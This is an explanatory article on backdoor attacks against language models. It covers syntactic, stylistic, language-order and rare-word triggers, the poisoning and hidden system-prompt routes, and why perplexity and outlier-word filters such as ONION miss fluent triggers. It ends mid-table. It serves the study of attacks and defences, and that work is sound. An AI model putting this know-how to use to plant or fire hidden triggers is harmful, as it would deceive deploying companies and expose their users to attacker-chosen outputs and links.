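# Syntactic, stylistic and natural-phrase backdoor triggers that pass input filters

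## Backdoor triggers and the filters that look for them

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that an attacker plants during training or configuration and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. The attacker may want a film review classifier to label a hostile review as favorable, or a chatbot to include a certain link in its reply. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger could be a patch in the corner of a picture, and extended them to text around 2019.

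Many early text triggers were odd strings of letters such as "cf", and defenders soon had filters that found them by looking for words that seemed out of place. Later attacks avoided odd words by using a sentence's structure, its style or emotional tone, or an ordinary phrase as the trigger. How well these triggers get past a filter depends on both the trigger and the kind of trigger the filter was designed to find.

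### How a backdoor gets into a model

Most of the early attacks poison the training data. The attacker takes some ordinary examples, adds the trigger to each, changes the label to the one the attacker wants, and returns them to the dataset. A model trained on this data learns both the task and the link between trigger and label. The person training it may be innocent and have downloaded the dataset from the internet. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) tested this on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, by adding a fixed sentence to between 50 and 500 negative reviews and labelling them "positive".

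Attackers can also plant a backdoor in the model itself. Most organizations download a language model and fine-tune it, which means a shorter round of training on their own data. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the weights (the learned numbers) of BERT, a widely used text model, before fine-tuning. The backdoor survived the victim's fine-tuning on clean data. Adding "cf" to one scathing review raised the model's confidence that it was positive from 0.10% to 100%. The attacker could usually use a similar public dataset instead of the victim's. The attack was less effective on spam detection, where the messages were long. Even with the victim's dataset, the full method got only 57.8% of spam emails classified as legitimate.

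The third route changes no weights. A supplier hides a conditional instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before each user's message, where the company deploying the model does not see it. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) study this attack in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* and also test backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model. In their scenario, a company connects the model to an assistant that reads support tickets and email. The attacker triggers the backdoor by filing a ticket, and the model then inserts the attacker's link into a draft reply that staff may forward.

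An input filter inspects or changes text before the model reads it. It can work without access to the model's internals, which matters when the model is accessible only through someone else's interface. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Probe Before You Talk* that the defender can then only send and receive text. Screening the training data is no substitute in this setting. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *ONION* that the one earlier text defense they knew of inspected training examples, so it could do nothing about a model that came with the backdoor already inside.

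### One sentence in five forms

The plain sentence below and its restructured version come from *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced sentence structure as a trigger. The other rows apply other kinds of trigger to the same sentence, and the biblical wording is only an illustration.

| Form | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Plain | There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer. |
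| Rare word inserted | There is no cf pleasure in watching a child suffer. |
| Fixed sentence added | I watched this movie. There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer. |
| Restructured | When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure. |
| Restyled | Verily, there is no gladness in beholding the suffering of a child. |

Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings as triggers for two reasons. A common word such as "the" would activate the backdoor on unrelated text and expose the attack, and later fine-tuning on text containing the word would overwrite its link to the backdoor. They used five strings ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb") that each appear fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books. This rarity also makes the triggers stand out to any filter that models normal English.

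The added sentence is ordinary English, but it is the same every time. In the last two rows, the trigger is a property of the whole text, either an opening subordinate clause or a particular style, rather than something inserted into it.

### How researchers score an attack

Attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing inputs on which the model produces the attacker's chosen output. Classification studies usually compute it only on inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's, because if the attacker's label is "favorable", a favorable review would count as a success even without a trigger. Kurita and colleagues, who call the metric "label flip rate", measured 4.2% on a sentiment model with no backdoor, since any classifier misclassifies some inputs as the attacker's label. For text generation, which has no labels, Wei and colleagues count the replies that contain the attacker's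 content.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A competent attacker keeps it close to that of a model without a backdoor. In the *Hidden Killer* experiments, BERT classified 92.20% of ordinary film-review sentences correctly without a backdoor and 90.88% with a rare-word backdoor, a gap that few users would notice. The false activation rate is the share of ordinary inputs that activate the backdoor although no one placed a trigger in them.

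Poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. It should be reported with any attack success rate because it indicates how much access the attacker needed. The 2019 LSTM experiments used rates from 0.5% to 5%. Qi and colleagues, who used sentence structure as the trigger, poisoned 20% or 30% of the training data depending on the model, which is a lot to corrupt unnoticed.

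### Perplexity and ONION

Filters that look for unnatural text need a number for "unnatural", and the usual one is perplexity. A language model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ), with the sum running over all N tokens.

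If the model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Adding one token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 to nine such tokens raises the perplexity to about 107, but adding it to 99 raises it only to about 54. (Both figures ignore that an odd word also makes the words after it less predictable.) A filter that checks only the perplexity of the whole text is therefore less likely to detect one strange word in a long document than in a short sentence.

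ONION, the outlier-word filter that most later work tests against, asks about each word separately. It computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text, then deletes word i and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of the word is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A large positive score means that removing the word made the text much more predictable. In the ten-token example, the odd token would score about 57. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the model. The defender sets the threshold on ordinary samples, as low as accuracy allows, or at zero when no samples are available. Qi and colleagues computed the perplexities with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and the ONION tests in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) still use it. Wei and colleagues score words with newer models and flag the whole input as suspicious if any word scores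 too high.

ONION works fairly well against rare-word triggers. Given 912 film-review sentences with one trigger word each, it deleted the trigger from 690. The attack succeeded on 18.12% of those 690 and on all the sentences that kept their trigger. ONION also deletes some harmless words, because unusual words can score as high as triggers. In the published examples, it deleted both the trigger "mb", which scored 86.88, and the word "soccer", which scored 86.90 in a sentence about a film's soccer action. Ordinary sentences lost an average of 0.63 words, mostly rare ones, but clean accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point across all the tests.

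Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, worked out why deletion exposes a rare word. For a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it, and a text T of m words, they prove that

PPL(T without wⱼ) ≤ C · [ TF(wⱼ) / p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) ]^(1/(m−1)) · PPL(T)^(m/(m−1)).

Here TF(wⱼ) is how often the deleted word occurs in the corpus behind the language model, p(wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁) is the probability of finding its two neighbors side by side, and C is a constant close to 1. When the deleted word is rare and its neighbors make a normal pair, as "no" and "pleasure" do on either side of "cf", the fraction is tiny and the perplexity has to fall. Because the theorem is an upper bound, it can guarantee this fall but cannot guarantee that deleting a normal word changes the perplexity little. To support that second claim, Yang and colleagues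 rely on an informal reading of the formula and an experiment with GPT-2. In film reviews containing "cf", deleting it always produced a perplexity in the lowest ten percent of those obtainable by deleting a single word.

### What each kind of filter takes for granted

A perplexity threshold rejects any input that scores above a cutoff, on the assumption that a trigger makes text unnatural. That assumption holds for the "cf" sentence but not for "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", which is slightly stiff but grammatical English.

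An outlier-word filter such as ONION makes a narrower assumption, that the trigger is a few removable words. It can catch a word that barely changes the sentence's total score. But deleting "watched" from "I watched this movie" makes the sentence read worse, so ONION gives the word a low score and keeps it. *RAP* (2021) gives much the same explanation for why ONION struggles with natural inserted sentences, though in the ONION paper's own tests the filter somewhat weakened that attack. When the trigger is the sentence's structure, there is no trigger word to delete. Qi and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the ONION paper, saying the filter would struggle to stop attacks based on sentence structure or word substitution.

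A rewriting defense paraphrases or translates every input without first looking for a trigger, on the assumption that the trigger disappears when the wording changes. *Hidden Killer* tests a version that machine-translates the text into Chinese and back into English. The assumption is plausible for "cf" and for a fixed sentence that the backdoor recognizes by its exact words. It is much less obvious for clause order or a solemn tone, which a good translation may well preserve. Rewriting also slightly changes the meaning of clean inputs, which causes some to be misclassified.

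### Three properties under the word "stealthy"

Papers on text backdoors often call a trigger stealthy, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *BITE* (2022) measures the model's stealth by its clean accuracy and separately rates the poisoned text for naturalness, suspiciousness, similarity of meaning and label correctness. The benchmark in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) uses sentence similarity and increases in perplexity and grammatical errors. Yang and colleagues set one criterion for the company running the system, which should not detect the trigger, and another for ordinary users, who should not set it off by accident.

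Judging input filters requires separate evidence on whether a trigger is fluent to a language model, whether it goes unnoticed by human readers, and whether it survives rewriting. *Hidden Killer* has data on all three properties and shows that they do not always occur together. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 sentences containing each kind of trigger with 160 ordinary ones and had three annotators vote on whether each sentence was human-written or machine-altered. The score is F1 on the altered sentences, which combines the share of them that the annotators caught with the share of sentences they labeled altered that really were; 100 would be perfect detection.

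| Trigger | Average perplexity (ordinary text: 224.36) | Human detection, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word inserted | 302.28 | 72.50 |
| Fixed sentence added | 249.19 | 86.77 |
| Restructured sentence | 186.72 | 9.90 |

The added sentence is harder to detect by perplexity than the rare word, but human readers spot it more easily, presumably because they notice the same remark about watching a movie again and again. A fluent trigger also doesn't necessarily survive rewriting. Translation into Chinese and back cut the added sentence's success rate by nearly half, but lowered the restructured sentence's rate by only a few points. The restructured trigger did far worse against a paraphraser that forced every sentence into a common structure, so a claim that a trigger is "robust to rewriting" needs to name the rewriter.

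Image research has the same problem. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers and found that attacks which barely alter the picture often leave large traces inside the model. They also warn against defining stealth as evasion of a particular defense, because defenses are incomplete and change over time. Although their measurements do not transfer to text, this warning also applies to text triggers.

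*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) notes that attackers can use perplexity to design triggers, just as defenders use it to detect them. Qi and colleagues discarded paraphrases with very high GPT-2 perplexity when they built their poisoned samples, and they also used GPT-2 to measure fluency. This selection, along with the syntax, probably helped bring the restructured sentences' average perplexity down to 186.72, below that of ordinary text.

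## Sentence structure as a trigger

The sentence "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure" activates a backdoor because of the order of its parts. An attacker who uses that order as a trigger needs an exact way to describe it and a tool that can rewrite other sentences to follow it, both of which came from earlier research on paraphrasing.

### Templates and the program that applies them

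A parser is a program that divides a sentence into nested phrases and labels each one. For "I like apples." it produces this tree, shown here on one line:

S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBP)(NP(NNS)))(.)

S is the whole sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. The innermost labels mark the pronoun, the verb and the plural noun. A syntactic template keeps only the top two layers of the tree. Here that leaves S(NP)(VP)(.), a subject followed by a predicate and a full stop. "She drove home." has the same template, though the two sentences share no words.

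The definition comes from Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. They built SCPN, a paraphraser that rewrites a sentence to fit a template. They trained it on more than 50 million pairs, each made up of an English sentence and an English machine translation of its Czech equivalent. The network learned to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, given the other's tree. A separate network expands a template into a full tree, so the user doesn't have to supply one. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a template that opens with a subordinate clause, SCPN wrote "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief".

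SCPN's paraphrases matched the requested template exactly only 51.6% of the time, although Iyyer and colleagues note that many of the others differed from it by a single phrase. Crowd workers compared 100 paraphrases with their originals and judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not paraphrases.

### From template to backdoor

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi and colleagues turned SCPN into an attack. They parsed every sentence in the training set and counted how often each template occurred. From the twenty templates most frequent in SCPN's own training data, they picked the one that was least common in the dataset they were poisoning. The model would then see few ordinary examples of the structure that contradicted the attacker's label. For all three of their datasets the choice was

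S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.)

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains that SBAR is a subordinate clause, such as one that starts with "when". A comma follows it, then the subject and predicate of the main clause, and then a full stop.

They then ran a random share of the training sentences through SCPN, gave the paraphrases the attacker's label and trained the model on the mixture. For example, SCPN changed the review "It doesn't matter that the film is less than 90 minutes." to "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter." by moving the subordinate clause to the front.

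The attacker later activates the backdoor by running a new input through SCPN in the same way. Triggered sentences need not share any particular word, although openers such as "when", "if" and "as" recur.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "syntactically-triggered" in a different sense, for backdoors that respond to explicit tokens, which are closer to "cf" than to a clause order.

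### Success against classifiers in 2021

Qi and colleagues tested the attack on SST-2 (positive and negative sentences from film reviews), OLID (offensive and inoffensive posts) and AG's News (news items in four topics). They attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. For BERT, they also tested the attack after the victim fine-tunes the poisoned model again on clean data. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with no defense in place.

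| Dataset (training examples) | BiLSTM | BERT | BERT after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (6,920) | 93.08 | 98.18 | 91.53 |
| OLID (11,916) | 98.38 | 99.19 | 99.03 |
| AG's News (108,000) | 98.49 | 99.92 | 99.52 |

The largest loss of clean accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, for the BiLSTM on SST-2, and most losses were below 1.5 points. The poisoning rate was 30% for the model whose backdoor had to survive clean fine-tuning and 20% for the other two. The researchers tuned these rates to maximize the attack's success while keeping the loss of clean accuracy on the validation data under two points.

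Without a defense, rare words and fixed sentences worked about as well as the structural trigger. In Qi and colleagues' results on AG's News, the fixed sentence scored slightly higher than the structural trigger against every model, although they claim that the structural trigger outperformed all the others. They suspect that the structural trigger was weaker on SST-2 because that dataset is small, and a model may need more examples to learn an abstract feature than a word. That is plausible, but the three datasets also differ in subject and sentence length.

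### Do models that see structure better make easier victims?

The BiLSTM was generally harder to backdoor than BERT, and the researchers thought this was because it represents sentence structure less well. To test this, they used SCPN to paraphrase half of SST-2. They then froze each victim model and trained a small classifier on top of it to tell the paraphrased sentences from the others. High accuracy would mean that the model's internal representation already contained the distinction.

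The classifier reached 78.4% on the BiLSTM, 96.58% on BERT and 93.23% on BERT after clean fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues say these scores are proportional to attack success and suggest that more powerful models might be more susceptible to backdoors.

The comparison between the BiLSTM and the directly used BERT fits that account, but the result for BERT after clean fine-tuning does not. That model recognized the paraphrases far better than the BiLSTM did (93.23% against 78.4%), yet the attack on it succeeded slightly less often (91.53% against 93.08%). Clean fine-tuning probably weakens the link between the structure and the attacker's label while leaving the model able to recognize the structure. If so, recognition is necessary for the attack but not enough to predict its success.

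Some of BERT's high score may be a result of the backdoor rather than an ability that made BERT vulnerable to it. The two BERT models differ only in their poisoning and in what happened after it, so the researchers must have run this test on models that had already gone through backdoor training. That training rewards a model for detecting SCPN's paraphrases.

### How rare the structure has to be

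Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT with six templates and measured the results on the SST-2 validation set. The example sentences below are only illustrations, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Template | Example | Share of training sentences | Approximate count | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(NP)(VP)(.) | The film drags. | 32.16% | 2,225 | 88.90 | 86.64 |
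| NP(NP)(.) | A waste of time. | 17.20% | 1,190 | 94.23 | 89.72 |
| S(S)(,)(CC)(S)(.) | The plot is thin, but the cast is good. | 5.60% | 388 | 95.01 | 90.15 |
| FRAG(SBAR)(.) | Because it can. | 1.40% | 97 | 95.37 | 89.23 |
| SBARQ(WHADVP)(SQ)(.) | Why did they bother? | 0.02% | 1 | 95.80 | 89.82 |
| S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.) | When it ends, you feel relief. | 0.01% | 1 | 96.94 | 90.35 |

The attack succeeds more often at every step as the template gets rarer, because fewer ordinary reviews contradict the rule the attacker wants the model to learn. If a third of the ordinary reviews share the trigger's structure, and half of those are hostile and correctly labeled, then a sixth of the ordinary reviews contradict that rule.

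Most of the gain in attack success from using a rarer template comes before the template is actually rare. Going from a template in 32.16% of sentences to one in 17.20% adds more than five percentage points, and going from there to one in almost no sentences adds fewer than three. An attacker could use a structure that appears in about one ordinary sentence out of six and still succeed 94.23% of the time. An attacker who expects a defense to look for unusual templates can therefore pick a common one, with slightly less success.

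The top row also suggests that BERT learned more than the structure S(NP)(VP)(.). If it had relied on structure alone, it would have mislabeled the ordinary negative reviews with that structure, which make up about 16% of the data if the structure is equally common in both classes. But clean accuracy was only 3.7 points lower than with the rarest template. BERT must have found another way to separate most of the poisoned sentences from ordinary ones with the same structure, and the wording typical of SCPN's paraphrases is an obvious candidate. With the rarest template, the structure and SCPN's wording nearly always occur together, so the 96.94% success rate does not show which of them activated the backdoor.

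### Fluent sentences with a rare structure

The trigger, an opening "when" clause, seems ordinary in English but unusual in SST-2. Its template is among the twenty most frequent in SCPN's huge training corpus, but it occurs only about once in 6,920 sentences in SST-2.

These facts are compatible because they concern different bodies of text. Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is in English generally, where "When you see a child suffer" is an ordinary opening. The template count measures how common a sentence structure is in one collection of film reviews, many of which are fragments or simple statements. A filter that scores words therefore detects little that is unusual, and ONION barely reduced this attack's success. Counting templates would be a more promising defense.

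However, the count of one in 6,920 probably exaggerates the difference. It includes only exact matches, and a single extra phrase at the top level gives a sentence a different template. One of the unaltered reviews that Qi and colleagues print is already close to the trigger, since it begins "As exciting as all this exoticism might sound", followed by a comma and a main clause.

Not all of the published paraphrases are fluent. "Because it doesn't take itself seriously, it's an improvement on the first blade" reads naturally, but the sentence about the 90-minute film is awkward. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (Hou, Yue and colleagues, 2024) includes much worse examples. SCPN turned "over and over again" into "when you get back, it's over", and "he seems to want both, but succeeds in making neither" into "as he seems to want, he's in trying and changing". Hou, Yue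 and colleagues chose these examples to promote a rival method, so they may not be typical, but they agree with the crowd workers' ratings of SCPN. Low perplexity doesn't rule out this kind of failure, because a sentence like "when you get back, it's over" is very predictable English even though it has lost the meaning of the original.

Hou and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model to write poisoned sentences that combine the same template with the subjunctive mood. Their version of the second example begins "Were he to aspire for both". It reads better, but it turns a critic's judgment into a hypothetical.

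### The same template in 7-billion-parameter models

All the success rates so far come from small classifiers that choose between two and four labels. *ConfGuard* (2025) uses SCPN and the same opening-clause template to make large language models produce whole sentences chosen by the attacker. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) replaces SCPN with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o and uses both the opening clause and the question template SBARQ(WHADVP)(SQ)(.). These are the two rarest structures in the 2021 frequency test.

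The fullest recent figures come from *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, published in May 2026, which uses two versions of the structural trigger as baselines for its own attack. The dynamic version varies the words within the template. The paper groups the static version with attacks that insert fixed text, so it may be closer to a fixed phrase than to the trigger in *Hidden Killer*. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data, which was 810 news items for AG's News and 364 instructions for Alpaca, a dataset of requests and replies. On Alpaca, an attack counts as successful if an automatic measure scores the reply as very similar in meaning to the attacker's chosen sentence.

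| Task and trigger | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, static structure | 99.30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AG's News, dynamic structure | 99.35 | 99.85 | 99.85 | 99.35 |
| Alpaca, static structure | 99.05 | 99.20 | 99.35 | 99.80 |
| Alpaca, dynamic structure | 98.75 | 98.05 | 96.75 | 98.55 |
| Alpaca, rare word "mn" | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These models learned the structure from a far smaller share of poisoned data than the 20% or 30% used in 2021. The dynamic trigger also reached 100% on Vicuna and Mistral in a third task, TREC, which sorts questions by type. Clean accuracy on AG's News fell by at most about three points.

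This fits the 2021 suggestion that more capable models are more susceptible, but it does not isolate capability as the cause, because the models, training method and trigger wording all changed together. The earlier study also chose its poisoning rate to maximize success, not to find the lowest rate that works. The near-total failure of "mn" on Alpaca is also strange, since a pair of ordinary inserted words succeeded 86% to 92% of the time in the same experiments. The failure therefore reflects that particular baseline more than word triggers in general. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* does not test much larger models.

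Instructions also fit the template badly. One published example asks the model to rewrite the sentence "I enjoy skiing every winter". With the dynamic trigger, it becomes "If you rewrite the sentence, we enjoy skiing every winter", which no longer asks for anything. An English command normally has no stated subject, but this template requires one in its main clause, so recasting a command usually turns it into a statement. A person reading the input might well wonder what the user wanted.

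On Alpaca, further training on clean data cut the static trigger's success on Llama 2 from 99.05% to 0.55%, while the dynamic trigger kept 85.45%. On AG's News the result was reversed: the static trigger kept 99.70%, while the dynamic one fell to 4.25%. The researchers attribute the second result to the lack of instructions in the clean news data, so that training on it changes how the model handles the news text, where the dynamic trigger sits, but leaves its associations with the instruction intact. That does not explain why the static trigger kept 85.00% on Alpaca with Vicuna, a close relative of Llama 2. Whether a structural backdoor survives retraining seems to depend on where the trigger appears and on the model.

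### Structure across a paragraph

A sentence template does not fit every text. For example, a template that needs a stated subject cannot be applied to "Love it. Going to order another one." without inventing one. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a paragraph-level trigger, a fixed order of languages. The method divides a text, whatever its content, into segments and translates each into its assigned language, so a paragraph might run from Chinese to English to German.

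They tested this order on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B after poisoning 5% of 4,000 training examples. The attack succeeded every time on SST-2 and on predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. On question answering, it succeeded 100% of the time with Llama-3-8B, 91.0% with Qwen2-7B and 92.5% with Qwen2-1.5B. A biblical style trigger succeeded only 56.0%, 31.0% and 32.5% of the time on the same task. With Llama-3-8B, the language trigger's success rate passed 90% once the poisoning rate exceeded 3%. Three other arrangements, including German followed by Chinese, worked almost as well.

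Zheng and colleagues also ran the kind of control that would have settled the doubt about SCPN. They produced the test inputs with a different translation program, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. It fell to zero when they replaced one language with another, and also when they broke the pattern by removing a language and swapping two. So the models had learned which languages appear and in what order, rather than one translator's wording. For the review-rating and question-answering tasks, the training data also included ordinary texts in each of the three languages with correct answers, so the models could not learn to treat any single language as the trigger.

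The evidence that this trigger is hard to notice is weaker. The poisoned texts had lower perplexity than texts from the rival attacks, but the researchers translated all non-English parts into English before measuring it, so the figures reflect the fluency of the translation rather than of the mixed text a filter would receive. How odd the mixture looks also depends on the setting. A multilingual support desk may see such messages every day, but a film review in Chinese, English and German would stand out in SST-2, which is entirely English.

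Their defense tests have a similar limitation, because the researchers applied both defenses to the training data as well as to the test inputs. The model could therefore learn whatever traces of the trigger each defense left behind. A version of ONION that deletes whole sentences left the attack's success at 97.5% or higher on all three tasks, and translating every input into one language reduced it to between 33.0% and 35.5%. Zheng and colleagues point out that machine-translated text has its own patterns of wording, which an attacker could use as a trigger. If a company instead puts a translator in front of a model that already contains the backdoor, the single-language input should not activate it, according to the researchers' control test.

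## Writing style and emotional tone as triggers

A style trigger is looser than a syntactic template, which fixes the order of a sentence's parts. The trigger is the manner of the whole text, and two texts in the same style may share neither a template nor a distinctive word. *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines style as "common patterns of lexical choice and syntactic constructions" that are independent of meaning. An attacker can therefore, in principle, make a hostile review sound biblical without making it less hostile.

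### Is "betwixt" a style or a trigger word?

In describing their BadStyle attack, Wei and colleagues illustrate biblical style with a question about databases. The original asks which data structure can represent "a relationship between two or more entities". In the rewrite, the structure "shall be fashioned to portray the bond betwixt two or more entities".

"Betwixt" is part of the style by the definition above, which includes word choice. But it is also a rare word, so a model could learn to react to it just as it would to "cf". To distinguish these cases, one could add "betwixt" to a plain sentence and, separately, change it to "between" in a biblical one. If the backdoor fires in the first test but not in the second, the trigger is the word rather than the style. The BadStyle experiments do not include these tests.

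The 2021 study offers some indirect evidence, because two of its four published Bible-style sentences contain no archaic or religious words. One of them, "The jab is short, carefully placed and precise", was rewritten from a review that called a film's jabs "dead-center". If about half of all such rewrites lack these words, a backdoor that fires on about 95% of the rewrites must respond to something besides them, possibly a biblical rhythm or the habits of the rewriting program.

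Restyling preserves meaning only roughly, although the definition requires meaning to stay fixed. In the same set of examples, "a stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord". One BadStyle rewrite turned the database question, about which data structure to use, into a three-step procedure for checking one. Qi and colleagues also had people compare 200 restyled film reviews with the originals, and the sentiment matched in only 49.5% of them. That figure exaggerates the problem, since the researchers had selected rewrites that fooled a classifier.

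### From style transfer to a chatbot's habits

The 2021 study restyled text with a program called STRAP. A paraphraser first rewords the sentence, removing most of its original style. A second model, trained for one target style, then rewrites the result in that style. For the biblical style, for example, STRAP's developers ran biblical text through the paraphraser and trained the second model to turn the paraphrases back into the original text.

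Qi and colleagues tried five styles for their trigger. For each one, they trained BERT to tell restyled film reviews from ordinary ones, then chose the style that BERT recognized best.

| Style | BERT's accuracy at recognizing it (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69 | 94.70 |
| Romantic poetry | 93.09 | 91.61 |
| Shakespeare | 92.64 | 91.94 |
| Song lyrics | 92.59 | 91.49 |
| Tweets | 78.43 | 72.30 |

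Tweet style is the weakest trigger, perhaps because it can read like ordinary English. In one published example, STRAP's tweet version of a review begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about", while the biblical version recommends the film "to them that are unlearned".

The table also helps separate the effect of style from traces left by the program. All five styles go through the same paraphraser, so any trace it leaves is also in the tweets, which BERT recognized only 78.43% of the time. That trace therefore cannot explain most of the result for biblical style. But each style also has its own second model, which may leave its own trace.

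Across film reviews, hate speech and news topics, the style attack succeeded between 90.22% and 97.96% of the time on BERT and two smaller variants. Rare-word and fixed-sentence triggers succeeded at least 99.6% of the time in every test, so style was slightly harder to learn. The style backdoor also lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.4 points. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that success rates like these overstate how much the trigger contributes.

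Besides poisoning the training data, the researchers trained the model to classify each example as poisoned or clean, so that it would learn stylistic differences. Without this second task, the attack's success rate on film reviews with BERT fell from 94.70% to 92.16%, so poisoned data alone was nearly enough for a small classifier.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed the same idea under the name LISM in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*. They tested it on five model architectures, three security-related tasks and three styles. They mainly argue that because each sentence gets its own paraphrase, the poisoned examples share almost no words or phrases that a defense could find.

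*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents BGMAttack, in which ChatGPT rewords each text without being given a named style. The rewording keeps the text's sentiment and approximate length, and the traces it leaves serve as the trigger. The idea is that a language model is more likely than a human writer to produce certain word sequences, and that a classifier can learn the difference.

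With about 15% of the training data poisoned, BGMAttack had an average success rate of 97.35% on BERT across five datasets. On AG's News, poisoning 3% of the data was enough for a 91.02% success rate. The attack worked better on longer texts, which give the classifier more words in which to detect the trace. On SST-2, where reviews average 19 words, the success rate was 90.24% and clean accuracy fell by more than five points. On three sets of longer reviews, the success rate was above 99%.

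The structural trigger from *Hidden Killer* did much worse on the same long reviews, at 42.56% to 58.20%, because its paraphraser is built for single sentences. The paraphraser reduced a complaint about fake silver jewelry to "when it did it, this product was not true to its words". A style can be applied to text of any length, which gives it a practical advantage over a sentence template.

ChatGPT's version of that complaint is complete but conspicuous. It rewrote "Turned my finger green" as "my digit acquired a green hue", which is so stilted that the supposedly unnamed style looks recognizable. Li and colleagues also tried BART, an older model that summarizes text. Its success rate averaged 96.89% even though its version of the complaint was gibberish, so a high success rate doesn't show that the triggered text is fluent or keeps its meaning.

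Li and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of using an unnamed style as a trigger. ChatGPT changes over time, so the attacker may no longer be able to produce the trigger if a later version rewords text differently.

### BadStyle and hidden instructions

In BadStyle, Wei and colleagues return to named styles, keeping Bible, Poetry and Shakespeare from the earlier work and adding three that fit better in business messages: Informal, Legal and Structure, which lays out a request as logical steps. They used LLaMA-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, to rewrite text in these styles. In a comparison on 200 news items, its rewrites produced substantially more successful attacks than STRAP's.

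The researchers tested seven models, none newer than early 2025. Five have open weights: Mistral 7B, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The first route is a hidden system prompt that names the style, specifies what the model should do when a request is written in it, and gives a few examples with and without the style. The "betwixt" question matters less here because the model uses what it has already learned about biblical language and does not have to infer the trigger from poisoned training data.

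On AG's News, the Bible style succeeded 96.68% of the time on average across the seven models, Shakespeare 98.95% and Poetry 91.23%. DBPedia, which has 14 categories, was harder to attack. The Bible style reached 99.29% there with GPT-4 but 52.43% with Phi-4 and 54.07% with Mistral. A fixed sentence beat it on six of the seven models on DBPedia, although Wei and colleagues describe their styles as competitive with or better than older triggers.

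A test with customer-support tickets is closer to the attack's intended use. The attacker writes the hidden prompt using general instructions, without knowing what the deployed assistant will do. The table shows how often the model inserted the attacker's content into its reply to a restyled ticket.

| Trigger | Phi-4 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 31.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
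| Poetry | 30.5 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Shakespeare | 23.0 | 3.0 | 88.5 |
| Informal | 29.5 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| Legal | 35.5 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| Structure | 41.0 | 94.5 | 88.0 |
| Rare word "cf" | 36.5 | 43.5 | 90.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack this way, because the attack depends on the model understanding the hidden instruction. The gap between Phi-4 and the OpenAI models supports this. The pattern is less regular between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since three of the six styles did slightly or clearly worse on GPT-4. The 3.0% for the Shakespeare style on GPT-3.5 is also odd, since the similar-sounding Bible style reached 89.5%.

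### BadStyle and fine-tuning

The second route is to train an adapter. Wei and colleagues took 500 instructions from Alpaca and poisoned 20% of them. In each poisoned example, the attacker's content follows the model's normal answer. They trained each of four models twice, first in the ordinary way and then with an added training objective. Each cell gives the two attack success rates in percent, in that order.

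| Trigger | Mistral | LLaMA-3.1 | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
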